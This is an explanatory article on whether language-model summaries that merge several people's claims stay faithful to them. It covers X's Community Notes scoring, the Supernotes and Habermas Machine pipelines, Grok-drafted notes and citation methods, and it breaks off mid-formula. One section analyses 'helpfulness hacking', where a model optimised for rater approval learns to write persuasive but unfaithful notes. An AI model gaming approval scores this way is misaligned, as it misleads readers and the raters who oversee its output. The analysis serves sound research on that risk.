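# Faithfulness when language models merge several people's claims into one summary

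## What makes a merged summary faithful

A summary is faithful when it keeps to what its sources state. The term comes from research on automatic summarization, where a fluent summary can still contain claims that are absent from the source. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widened the problem because people now use them to merge several authors' writing into one text. The inputs may be fact-checking notes, opinions sent to a public consultation, news articles or reports of medical studies. A *source claim* is a human-written statement that the model receives as input. A *merged summary* is the single text that the model writes from several source claims.

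### Three notes and one merged note

The social network X displays short corrections, called Community Notes, under misleading posts. Users propose and rate the notes. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model combine several proposed notes into one, which they call a Supernote. Their opening example shows three proposed notes, each from a different contributor, and the Supernote that combines them. The notes respond to a post announcing that President Biden, if re-elected, would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans.

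In the court note, a contributor wrote that "POTUS does not have authority to cancel debt", that the Supreme Court had ruled on an earlier attempt to cancel student loans, and that Biden therefore could not keep the promise. The note links to an NPR article about the ruling. In the blunt note, a contributor wrote that Biden was not going to do it because he was already president, so re-election would change nothing, and because "He does not have the power to do this". That note names a website but does not link to any evidence. The credit note is a single sentence about the Biden administration's plan to ban medical debt from credit reports, with a link to ABC News.

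The merged note has two sentences. Set against the three notes, clause by clause, it looks like this:

| Merged note | Nearest wording in the three notes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Biden "does not have the authority to" cancel medical debt | Court note: no authority "to cancel debt". Blunt note: no "power to do this" | Debt in general becomes medical debt |
| "unilaterally" | None | New limit on the claim |
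| "as indicated by the Supreme Court's ruling on student loan forgiveness" | Court note: "SCOTUS ruled on previous attempt to cancel student loans" | A remark becomes evidence |
| "However" | None | New contrast |
| "his administration is working to ban medical debt from credit reports" | Credit note: the administration "plans to ban" it | A plan becomes work under way |

A source *supports*, or entails, a statement if a careful reader of the source would conclude that the statement is true. By that test, both the court note and the blunt note support the merged note's opening claim about medical debt, provided the reader knows which post they answer. None of the contributors used the words "medical debt" in a sentence about presidential authority. But the contributor who wrote the court note denied a power over debt in general, which includes medical debt, and the contributor who wrote the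 blunt note denied the power "to do this" in answer to a post about medical debt.

The word "unilaterally" is harder to judge. A president with no authority to cancel debt has no authority to cancel it alone, so the court note logically supports the narrower claim. But the word may lead readers to think Biden could cancel medical debt with Congress's help, which none of the three contributors had suggested.

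The phrase "as indicated by" goes further than the court note, which puts only a comma between the statement about authority and the remark about the ruling. The contributor probably meant the ruling as a reason, since the next sentence concludes that Biden could not keep his promise. But the note doesn't state that reasoning, while the model explicitly asserts that a ruling on student loans is evidence about medical debt. A lenient checker would accept the phrase as a fair reading of the note, but a strict one would mark it as an *unsupported claim*, meaning a statement that no source or combination of sources supports. Any count of unsupported claims therefore depends on how strict the checker is.

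The model also left out the prediction that Biden would break his promise and the point that re-election would change nothing. Every summary omits something, but an omission makes a summary unfaithful when the missing words limited a claim that stayed in. Words or clauses that limit a claim's certainty, scope or conditions are called *caveats*. "Plans to" in the credit note is a caveat because it means that no ban is yet in force. "Is working to" preserves most of that meaning. If the model had written that the administration "has banned" medical debt from credit reports, it would have kept the topic and the link but lost the caveat.

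*Attribution* is the link from a statement in the summary to the source or sources it came from. The merged note keeps the NPR and ABC News links with the right sentences, but a reader cannot tell that three people wrote the material or who wrote what. If the model had put the ABC News link behind the sentence on presidential authority, that would have been a *misattribution*, which credits one source with a statement that another supports. The court note would still have supported the sentence, but the link would have led to an article about credit reports. Researchers measure attribution with citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that contribute to such support.

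A merged summary is *faithful* when the source claims support everything in it, it keeps the conditions attached to those claims, and it cites the right source for each statement.

### Faithful and accurate

A summary is faithful if it correctly represents its sources and *accurate* if it matches the facts, and it can be either one without the other. Suppose the court note misstated the Supreme Court's decision. A merged note that repeated the error word for word would be faithful but inaccurate. If, instead, Congress could lawfully cancel medical debt, the word "unilaterally" would make the merged note more accurate than the court note but less faithful to what the contributor wrote. A model that silently corrects its sources may help readers, but they can no longer rely on the summary as a record of what the contributors claimed.

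A merged fact-checking note relies on the contributors' notes, which in turn rely on the pages they link to. The merged note can therefore match the contributors' notes and still make a claim that the linked pages don't support. Checking it against the contributors' notes requires only the texts in the table above. Checking it against the linked pages requires opening the NPR article to find out whether the Court ruled on a president's power over debt in general or only on a particular plan for student loans.

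Automatic checks do little to test the lower layer. De and colleagues discard any candidate Supernote with a link that is invalid or missing from the original notes, which stops the model from inventing sources. X has a comparable rule for the automated programs that now write some of its notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new program must submit 50 trial notes, and at least 95 percent of them must have links that load. But a page can load and still have nothing to do with the claim. Volunteers have to read the page to find out, and the system gives them some reason to skip it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) points out that a contributor can justify a "not helpful" rating by naming one obvious flaw, whereas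 a "helpful" rating typically requires checking that the sources support the note.

An opinion, such as a response to a public consultation saying that a town should close its high street to cars, usually has no source behind it to check. A summary of many such opinions can still be inaccurate, for instance by misstating how many people held them, but the main question is whether it represents the respondents' views as they expressed them.

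### Why several sources are harder than one

A person summarizing one article usually works from a position its author has settled on and evidence arranged to support it, but several authors who wrote independently have not agreed on a position or arranged their evidence together.

Sources can repeat each other. The claim that Biden lacks the power to cancel the debt appears in both the court note and the blunt note, and the merged note states it once. That is sensible compression here, because the blunt note contains no evidence and adds only a second person making the same claim. If the model had written that "several fact-checkers confirm" the claim, it would have presented repetition as corroboration. In a consultation, the number of people making a claim matters more. If 400 of 500 respondents ask for the same thing and one asks for something else, a summary that lists both requests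 side by side gives a badly wrong impression, even though it contains no false statement.

Sources also conflict. A fourth contributor might write that an existing law already lets the government forgive some medical debts. The model could report both positions and credit each to its author, or it could pick one. It could also write that the president's authority over medical debt "is limited", which is vague enough to fit both notes. The reader would then not learn of the disagreement, and checking the summary one sentence at a time could not reveal the omission, because every source would support the sentence.

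Finally, a statement may be supported only by several sources together. De and colleagues give this as a main reason for merging, since useful context is often scattered across notes. In their example, no single contributor wrote that Biden cannot cancel medical debt but that his administration is working on a smaller measure. The court note and the credit note together support that statement, and a checker who compared it with one note at a time would wrongly reject it. However, a model can also join two supported statements with a connection that no source made. In "Because the Supreme Court blocked cancellation, the administration turned to credit reports", each half would have a source, but the causal link would not. The actual merged note uses "However", a weaker connection that the model also added.

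### How Community Notes works

X, then called Twitter, started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) report in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that contributors need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the site's rules to join. New contributors can only rate notes. A contributor's rating score rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually receives and falls when it does not, and those who reach a score of 5 can start writing notes. According to X, its staff cannot edit the notes.

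Since September 2025, automated writers have also been able to propose notes, though people still rate them. One of these writers, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes that were shown publicly in the four weeks that Miller and colleagues measured in June 2026. The Supernotes experiments predate this change, whereas a model that merged today's notes would often be merging the output of other models.

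Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the note has one of three statuses. *Currently Rated Helpful* means everyone on X can see it under the post. *Currently Rated Not Helpful* means its ratings are unfavorable. Every other note is in *Needs More Ratings*, as all three medical-debt notes were. A note can have that status because it has too few ratings to score, or because it has plenty of ratings but too little agreement. A note needs five ratings to receive a score, but Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for display at ten, and 54 percent of the notes in *Needs More Ratings* have fewer than ten.

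Until February 2022 the rule was a simple supermajority. As Bertani and colleagues recount, a note went on display if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful. A large group of like-minded contributors could meet that bar without persuading anyone else. The replacement, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, designed at Twitter, is a bridging algorithm, one that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), with this formula:

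predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures one person's leniency, since some people approve of nearly everything. The two factors, one for the rater and one for the note, represent viewpoint. Raters who have tended to approve of the same notes get similar factors, and raters who have tended to disagree get factors with opposite signs. The product of the rater's and note's factors raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note intercept, which is the note's *helpfulness score*, is the helpfulness left over after accounting for leniency and viewpoint.

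A computer finds the values that make the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty five times higher on the intercepts (0.15) than on the factors (0.03). When viewpoint and general helpfulness could both explain an approval, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint.

A small invented case shows the effect. Let the overall mean be 0.3, let every rater have an intercept of 0, and let the raters form two camps, with factors of −1 and +1. With those values fixed, and with the published penalties, three notes with ten ratings each come out as follows:

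| Note | Helpful ratings, camp −1 | Helpful ratings, camp +1 | Share helpful | Note factor | Note intercept | 84 percent rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-camp note | 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | −0.58 | 0.12 | shown | not shown |
| Lopsided note | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.50 | 0.20 | shown | not shown |
| Cross-camp note | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.49 | not shown | shown |

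To match the ratings on the lopsided note, the formula has to predict about 1 for one camp and about 0 for the other. The note intercept moves both predictions in the same direction, so it can only raise them by 0.2, from the mean of 0.3 to the midpoint of 0.5. The factors then add 0.5 for one camp and subtract 0.5 for the other. On the cross-camp note, both camps average 0.8, so there is no difference between them for viewpoint to explain, and the intercept accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.3 to 0.8. On the one-camp note, ten approvals from one side could reflect a good note or a partisan one. Because the penalties are unequal, the algorithm attributes most of the approval to viewpoint until someone from the other camp rates the note.

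Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for displaying a note at an intercept of 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below is Currently Rated Not Helpful, and anything between the two values stays in Needs More Ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the same display threshold, but X keeps adjusting the system, so the figure is best read as approximate. The real calculation estimates all the terms at once from the whole history of ratings, and it runs twice. After the first run, the 2022 version dropped raters whose early ratings matched notes' provisional status less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters.

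Bertani and colleagues caution against reading the rater factor as a measure of party politics, since the algorithm infers it from rating patterns alone and may pick up other kinds of disagreement. A note's viewpoint also does not determine by itself whether the note is published. In *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the main viewpoint factor was no better than chance at distinguishing published notes from rejected ones, and the note intercept accounted for the separation.

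A displayed note can also be taken down, because contributors keep rating it after it appears. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. Only 10 percent were displayed, and 30.2 percent of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, contributors whose views differed from its author's increasingly rated it down.

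The same scoring applies to notes that models write. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, which its model Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) uses the note intercept to compare successive drafts. A high intercept is evidence that people with different outlooks found a note useful. It is weaker evidence that the note is true. Wojcik and colleagues themselves worried that large groups might approve of a misleading note because it fitted what they already believed. A high intercept is not direct evidence of faithfulness, because the formula has no term for whether a merged note matches the notes that went into it.

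### Three views on merging

People disagree about how much that gap matters. Some think a model should merge the claims and people who usually disagree should rate the result, because their shared approval is a better test of a correction than any single contributor's wording. Others think every sentence of the summary should link to its supporting source, so that readers can check the text without trusting the model or the raters. Still others would keep the claims separate, each in its author's own words, because readers need to know who claimed what, and how firmly, to judge the claims, and merging removes that information.

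## The case for merging claims and letting people who disagree rate the result

Contributors propose far more corrective notes than X displays. De et al. (2024), who designed Supernotes, found that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note displayed none. They also report that 12.5 percent of posts had a displayed note, which would put the share without one at 87.5 percent.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found a similar gap in a newer sample. They collected posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Contributors had written notes on 4,565 of those posts, but only 968 displayed one, leaving 79 percent without a visible note. The lower figure is weak evidence of improvement, because users had already singled out these posts as doubtful. The count also includes notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, which X's rules keep off the post.

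A note can fail for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, found that 79.5 percent of the notes written by humans between September 2025 and March 2026 had the status Needs More Ratings. Some of these had dozens of mostly favorable ratings, but a filter held them back because the approval came from one side of the political spectrum.

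Merging is meant for notes with this kind of one-sided support. A Biden supporter might have found the blunt note on medical debt hostile, while an opponent might have read the credit note as an advertisement for the administration. But each note contained a fact the other side could accept, so a neutral note with both facts gives both sides a reason to approve. The bridging formula would attribute approval of each separate note to the raters' viewpoints, but approval of the merged note could count toward its intercept.

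Merging claims could also save volunteers' effort and get notes displayed sooner. The R Street Institute counts about 908 volunteer ratings for every human-written note that X displays, and much of that effort goes to notes that only raters see. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its displayed note, whereas a post gets half its reposts in about 6.25 hours on average. If the proposed notes already contain the facts, combining them should be quicker than waiting for one contributor to write the perfect note.

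However, merging can only work with notes that exist. In Wack and Warren's sample, 84 percent of the questioned posts had no note of any kind. Those posts need people to write notes, so a better way of combining notes would not help them.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a position paper written partly by members of X's Community Notes team, Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue that trust comes "not from who drafts the notes, but from who evaluates them". They would let both people and models write notes for a shared pool, but only people would rate them. On this view, a merged note is only a proposal, and human raters decide whether it appears under a post, as they do for a note written by a volunteer.

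### How the Supernotes pipeline works

A language model receives a post and a subset of the notes that contributors have proposed for it, and writes a single note from them. The pipeline repeats this with different subsets to collect 100 candidates. Variety helps because nobody knows in advance which notes combine well. For medical debt, one candidate might join the court note to the credit note, and another might add the blunt note's remark that Biden was already president.

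A second model, trained on past Community Notes ratings, then predicts how individual contributors would rate each candidate. It can predict that one contributor would rate a candidate "helpful" and another would rate the same candidate "not helpful." The pipeline assembles a simulated jury of contributors, predicts each juror's rating of every candidate, and combines the predictions into one score per candidate. A candidate that most jurors find helpful should score higher than one that half of them like and half dislike.

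Candidates must also pass filters based on principles of good fact-checking. They must use neutral language, avoid speculation, add no links to those in the original notes, and fit within X's 280-character limit for notes. The highest-scoring candidate that meets these conditions becomes the Supernote. De et al. tested the Supernotes on recruited participants, not on X.

The link filter rejected 8 percent of GPT-4o-mini's candidates for invalid links, and 22 percent of those from the older GPT-3.5. The prompt had told the model that it "should not add/ make-up new facts", so the instruction did not reliably keep the models to their sources. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably invent fewer links. Software can spot a new link by comparing two lists of addresses, but a new factual claim is much harder to catch, and the pipeline has no filter that compares each sentence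 with the source notes.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, which applies much the same design to opinions. Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a few sentences answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, and giving their reasons. A language model then drafts a set of candidate statements, 32 for example, meant to express what the group has in common.

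A second model, the personalized reward model, reads one participant's opinion alongside a candidate statement and produces a score for how much that person would like it. To train it, the researchers had participants rank four candidates at a time and split each ranking into pairs. They then fitted the scores with a standard formula for preferences, the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

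If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that the person is equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that the person will prefer A about 73 percent of the time.

The system uses the scores to predict how each participant would rank all the candidates, then holds a simulated election with those rankings as ballots. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A statement that beats every other statement head to head wins outright. If the results run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest win. The researchers chose it partly because near-copies of a candidate do not alter the outcome, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates and many of them are alike. Averaging scores would let a participant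 gain influence by exaggerating, and using rankings avoids this.

The participants themselves then rank the leading statements and write critiques of the winner. The model drafts new candidates from the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the participants rank those. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. A round on a single question takes about 15 minutes.

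When the researchers removed parts of the system one by one, they found that the simulated election, which predicts and aggregates preferences, increased participants' endorsement more than any other part. That supports selecting by approval, at least if approval is the goal.

In this arrangement, unlike in Supernotes, the people who judge the group statement are the people whose opinions went into it, so a participant who reads "we all agree that fines are unfair" can object that she never said that. Someone rating a Supernote usually didn't write any of the underlying notes and may never have read them, so they can judge whether the text is useful but not easily whether it is faithful to the notes.

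### How Grok and contributors write a Collaborative Note

X's own experiment uses real raters from the start instead of the simulated jury. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), when a contributor requests a note on a post, the request also prompts Grok to draft one. At first, only "top writers", contributors with a strong record of helpful notes, could trigger a draft.

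According to De and colleagues' 2026 study of Collaborative Notes, the system next gathers the post, the comments, any images or video, and any existing notes. Grok assesses the post's accuracy, checks possible sources and writes a draft. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, are stylistically odd or get a low accuracy score from a model. After a rejection, the system tries again, up to ten times.

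Retries make a gate weaker than its error rate on a single draft suggests. Suppose there is no good evidence about a post, so every draft is bad, and the gate wrongly passes 5 percent of bad drafts. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten drafts passes is about 40 percent. In practice a gate will often reject similar drafts for the same reason, which would lower that chance.

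A draft that passes goes to contributors, who rate it and can suggest changes in their own words. The system readily revises a note rated "not helpful", but sets a very high bar for changing one already on display unless it turns out to be inaccurate. Before revising, the system considers whether there are new developments in the story, whether to adopt any suggestions and whether the new text would differ in substance. It tells contributors whether it accepted their suggestions. After two weeks without a change, the note's status locks.

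Between February and early May 2026, Grok's revisions incorporated 37.7 percent of suggestions that criticized a source and 31.3 percent of those that proposed editorial changes, but only 1.2 percent of moral or personal judgments. That is roughly what one would want from a fact-checker, although the study used a language model to decide which suggestions counted as adopted. Of all suggestions, 48.8 percent contained neither a link nor a checkable claim.

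Whether a Collaborative Note is a merged summary depends on the post. The system reads any existing notes, but 76.5 percent of the posts in the study had no other note. On those posts, Grok combined its own research with contributors' comments on its drafts. A suggestion such as "the figure is from 2019, not 2024" counts as a source claim here, and the next version can be judged on whether it kept the claim intact. The first draft cannot be judged this way because no contributor had written a note for it to draw on.

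### Notes that Grok writes from its own research

Many of the notes X now shows were written without merging contributors' notes. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news outlet Indicator. The largest is the Community Writer.

Miller and colleagues describe a process with similar steps to the Supernotes pipeline but different inputs. Two versions of Grok search the web and X for evidence about a post, and each can write up to three drafts or none. A small model trained on past rating tags and note outcomes picks the best draft from each version. Further models, called rejectors, are meant to filter out drafts that raters would turn down. One compares a new draft with 200 recent notes, half of them successes and half failures, to avoid repeating known mistakes. Another takes screenshots of the post and the linked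 pages and checks, for instance, that a photograph supposedly taken out of context appears in the source.

After a note is submitted, another model monitors its ratings and, to save raters' time, can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it looks unlikely to succeed. People still make the final decision about which notes appear, as Li and colleagues proposed.

The success of these notes shows that people with different outlooks can approve of machine-written text. It doesn't show that merging human notes works, because the Community Writer relies on its own research rather than on human notes. Its output has to match only the linked pages, while a Supernote also has to match the contributors' notes.

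In June 2026, 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had no human-written proposal. If people write fewer notes because machines write them first, a system that merges community notes will have fewer and fewer human-written ones to merge. Li and colleagues list the loss of human writers' motivation among the risks of their own proposal.

### When approval selects the wrong candidate

The most serious objection is that selecting the candidate people are likely to approve of finds good notes only if people tend to approve of faithful ones. Li and colleagues raise this problem themselves, calling it "helpfulness hacking". A model that learns to maximize helpfulness scores may learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a pipeline that generates many drafts and keeps the most appealing one will select flawed drafts whenever they are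 more appealing.

Raters may well have a reason to prefer a note that overstates its sources. In the R Street Institute's data, the most common reason raters gave for marking an AI-written note as helpful was that it addressed the claim directly (71.8 percent of such ratings), and in two-thirds they ticked that it was clearly written. A note saying that a court ruling *shows* the president lacks a power is more direct than one that mentions the ruling and leaves the reader to work out its relevance. Dropping "plans to" makes a sentence shorter and crisper. But raters can also tag a note as containing incorrect information, and a note will lose support if a claim in it strikes them as invented.

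A toy example with invented numbers shows how much a small advantage in predicted approval can matter. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate summaries, 10 of which contain an unsupported claim. The pipeline scores each candidate for predicted approval and keeps the one with the highest score. Scores for the 90 faithful candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for the 10 unfaithful candidates have the same spread but a mean of 0.5.

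Half a standard deviation is a modest advantage, enough for an unfaithful candidate to beat a faithful one 64 percent of the time. But the best of 100 scores is typically around 2.6, far out in the tail, where the two groups differ more. An unfaithful candidate is e^(0.5x − 0.125) times as likely as a faithful one to score x, which is about 3.2 times at 2.6. The 10 unfaithful candidates are therefore as likely to produce that score as 32 faithful ones would be. Since there are 90 faithful candidates, the chance that a winner with that score is unfaithful is 32 out of 122, or 26 percent. Averaged over every possible winning score, the chance is 27 percent, even though only 10 percent of the candidates are unfaithful.

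The result depends on how many candidates there are and on which way the edge runs. The table gives the chance that the winner is unfaithful when a tenth of the candidates are:

| Number of candidates | Unfaithful ones score 0.5 lower on average | No difference | Unfaithful ones score 0.5 higher on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 27% |
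| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 34% |

If raters dislike unsupported claims even slightly, selection removes most of them, and generating more candidates helps. But more candidates make the problem worse if raters slightly prefer such claims. Resolving the dispute therefore requires knowing whether an unsupported claim in an otherwise decent note raises or lowers raters' approval. This may differ by subject, and we can't determine it from the high average helpfulness of a system's output.

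The simulated jury learned to predict ratings using notes that contributors wrote, but it has to judge notes that a model wrote. Li and colleagues make a related point about the bridging algorithm, which X tuned on the habits of human writers. The candidate with the highest predicted score may be the one people would like best, or the one whose appeal the jury overestimates most.

### Filters, human raters and revision

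Defenders of merging can answer that no one proposes to publish the top-scoring note unchecked. Filters screen the candidates before anyone sees the note, and human raters then judge it. In the toy case, a filter that caught half of the unfaithful candidates and no faithful ones would lower the winner's chance of being unfaithful from 27 to 15 percent. If raters approved unfaithful winners half as readily as faithful ones, the unfaithful share of approved notes would fall to about 16 percent without the filter and 8 percent with it, so two mediocre checks would more than offset the unfaithfulness that selection adds.

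The filters in Supernotes check tone, speculation, length and links, but they don't yet compare a candidate with its source notes. A candidate can therefore pass them all while asserting something that no contributor wrote. The gap is specific to this design, since a designer could add that comparison before the jury votes. How well it worked would depend on how reliably software can judge whether the source notes support a candidate.

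The human check is not fully independent of the simulated jury, because the jury is designed to imitate the raters. An appealing error that gets past the jury will tend to appeal to the raters too. Raters improve on the jury's prediction mainly when they do something the model did not, such as opening a link or remembering what the original notes said. They now have less time for that. Arora and colleagues report that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submitted notes rose by a factor of 1.59 while ratings per note fell by 35 percent, which implies that the total number of ratings barely grew. Li and colleagues anticipated this strain and suggested giving raters help, for example from two AI systems that argue for and against a note to expose its weak points.

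Revision is the strongest part of the reply, because it lets people repair a note, whereas a vote could only accept or reject it. The most common type of suggestion on Collaborative Notes, at 40.1 percent, challenged a claim, and when Grok adopted such challenges, the next version tended to score higher. But most people who rate a note don't rate its later versions. In De and colleagues' data, 40.9 percent of those who rated the first version of a note also rated the second, and 21.7 percent rated the fifth. If Grok garbled a correction in version three, most of the people reading that version would be new and would have no reason to know what the original suggestion was.

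In the Habermas Machine, the participants stay the same from one round to the next, and approval also means something different, because people can endorse a statement as a proposal even if it doesn't faithfully summarize their views. In one session on compulsory voting, the winning statement recommended that the government encourage turnout by means other than compulsion, which no participant had suggested. The statement was unfaithful as a summary of what they had written, but it may have been a good proposal, and people who read, criticize and then endorse a proposal have some claim to call it their own.

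Endorsement cannot do the same for a factual correction, since agreement between Democrats and Republicans does not change what the Supreme Court decided.

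## The case for tying every sentence to its source

A reader can find out what the Supreme Court decided by reading the ruling, but not from other people's approval of a note. Supporters of attribution therefore start from what readers can check. In a merged note, readers can't tell one contributor's careful claim from another's guess, or either from words the model added. If every sentence is tied to its source passage, readers can check the sentence they doubt without redoing the whole summary.

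*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) presents summarization methods for analysts who follow disasters and cyberattacks. These analysts cannot report anything without knowing its source, so an unsourced summary is useless to them even if it is entirely true.

Guan (2026) argues in *Attributable by Construction* that the link should also come from the writing process itself. A link that software adds to a finished text is a guess about where a sentence came from, and it can be wrong. If the model writes each sentence from a known passage, the link records which passage it used. The main methods differ in how much they rely on recording sources during writing rather than guessing them afterward.

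### Asking the model to cite as it writes

The simplest method is to number the sources and tell the model to put a source number after each sentence. This works with any model, but it doesn't guarantee correct citations, because the model generates them just as it generates the rest of the text. Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, call this a "soft" instruction that the model may ignore. They add that models tend to overlook sources in the middle of a long input.

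Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, observed a similar bias. When models had five biomedical documents to draw on, 81.8 percent of their citations went to the first two. In a merged fact-check, the same bias would favor the contributors whose notes came first in the prompt.

A stricter version controls which words the model can write. Yeginbergen and colleagues' program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document number or a quotation, and blocks any next word that would break the format or depart from the source. Every quotation is therefore in the document. However, the model sometimes cannot meet these constraints, and after three failed retries the system gives no answer. This happened about 40 percent of the time on one of the three question sets. The experiment used two small models, and larger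 ones would probably fail less often. Even a genuine quotation can be the wrong one, and the models found the right document more reliably than the right passage inside it.

### Matching finished sentences to sources

Another option is to let the model write freely and then have a second program search the sources for the passage that best fits each sentence. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with citing during writing, using the same small model for nearly all the methods. On a set of factual claims, the best system that cited while writing scored 94 percent for correctness but only 27 percent for coverage, the share of necessary citations it included. Matching afterwards scored 75 and 74 percent. On longer answers that drew on several sources, matching afterwards did better on both measures, with 42 against 21 percent for correctness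 and 75 against 37 percent for coverage. The systems differed in more than the timing of their citations, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

Matching guarantees that the link leads to a real passage, but the best match may be a poor one. Matching works better when the summary stays close to its sources. B and colleagues had one program extract the key sentences from a set of documents, then asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase only those. Analysts found that the matched passages supported these paraphrases more often than they supported summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote from the full documents. The test was fairly easy, though, because an extract typically had about five sentences and the analysts were shown three of them as possible support.

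A system can also trace only the phrases that a reader selects in the summary, as *LAQuer* (2025) does. This gives much shorter citations, but it requires many model calls and still has trouble with facts that the summary has taken out of their original context.

A matched passage may support a sentence without being the reason the model wrote it. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) calls the search for supporting text *corroborative* attribution and the search for the text that caused the output *contributive* attribution. In the medical-debt example, both the court note and the blunt note support the claim that Biden lacks the power to cancel the debt, but the model may have relied on only one. A reader can check the claim against either note, but a contributor who wants credit needs to know which one the model used.

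Researchers can measure how much a model relied on part of its input by hiding that part and seeing how much less likely the model's answer becomes. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates this with less computation from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. On one model, the estimate recovered 77 to 96 percent of the effect that researchers get by hiding each part in turn. When models answered questions about audio clips, the parts they cited mattered less to their answers than the parts this method picked out. The gap was much smaller for single sentences about documents, which are closer to merged notes.

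### Choosing the passages first

In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) have the model choose its sources before it writes. The model first copies out the source passages worth using, then sorts them into groups, one for each planned sentence. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from the passages in its group and the sentences already written. Those passages then serve as the sentence's citation, so no one has to search for a source afterwards.

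In news summaries, the resulting citations averaged 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sentence, against 844 when the model cited whole documents, and people needed less than half the time to check a fact. However, the model can still write something that its passages do not support. An automatic checker found support for 79.5 percent of the sentences in these summaries, against 88.7 percent when the model cited whole documents. This comparison favors long citations, because a whole document is more likely to contain the evidence somewhere. In question answering, the checker found support for 78.7 percent of sentences with the shorter citations and 49.8 percent with whole documents, partly because the model that cited whole documents left 27 percent of its sentences uncited.

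In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), the model writes a short program of operations on source sentences, such as combining two of them. The program shows which sentences went into the result.

### Quoting the sources word for word

Quotation ties a sentence most closely to its source. In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) had models copy the factual parts of an answer from several sources and write only the words that connect them. A summary of the medical-debt notes written this way would read something like this: contributors wrote that "POTUS does not have authority to cancel debt" and that the administration "plans to ban medical debt from credit reports". This version keeps "plans to" and does not include "unilaterally".

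People checked quoted answers more than twice as fast, per word, as paraphrased answers with citations. They rated the model's quoted answers as slightly less fluent, but they gave almost perfect marks to human-written answers in the same format, so the format itself did not cause the lower ratings.

A copied sentence keeps its wording, but its meaning can change in a new context. The blunt note's "He does not have the power to do this" is about canceling medical debt. If a model placed it after a sentence about credit reports, the quotation would be accurate but the reader would come away believing something false. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes of this kind remain possible. The extraction prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) avoids connecting words altogether by telling the model to return exact passages and never to paraphrase. But the output is then a list of extracts that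 the reader has to merge.

### Building the summary from claims

When two contributors make the same point in different words, a system that stores passages or quotations has no record that they agree. Guan's system, CAMS, works with claims instead. Each claim is a short statement that makes sense on its own and comes with the exact source words behind it.

First, a language model breaks each document into claims. For each claim, it gives a reworded version that stands alone, a quotation and the document's name. Guan uses ordinary software rather than the model to locate the quotation in the document, because models miscount. The software accepts an exact match or one that is at least 85 percent similar, and otherwise discards the claim.

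The system then groups claims that have similar meanings. Similarity alone would put "30 killed" and "47 killed" together, so the system merges two claims only if a second model finds that each entails the other. Each merged cluster keeps the quotations from all its documents. The system also checks for contradictions between clusters, so that the summary can report both sides.

To decide what goes into the summary, the system gives each cluster a base score for its importance and for how well its own quotations support it. It then subtracts a penalty for repetition:

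score = base score − 0.5 × similarity to the closest cluster already chosen

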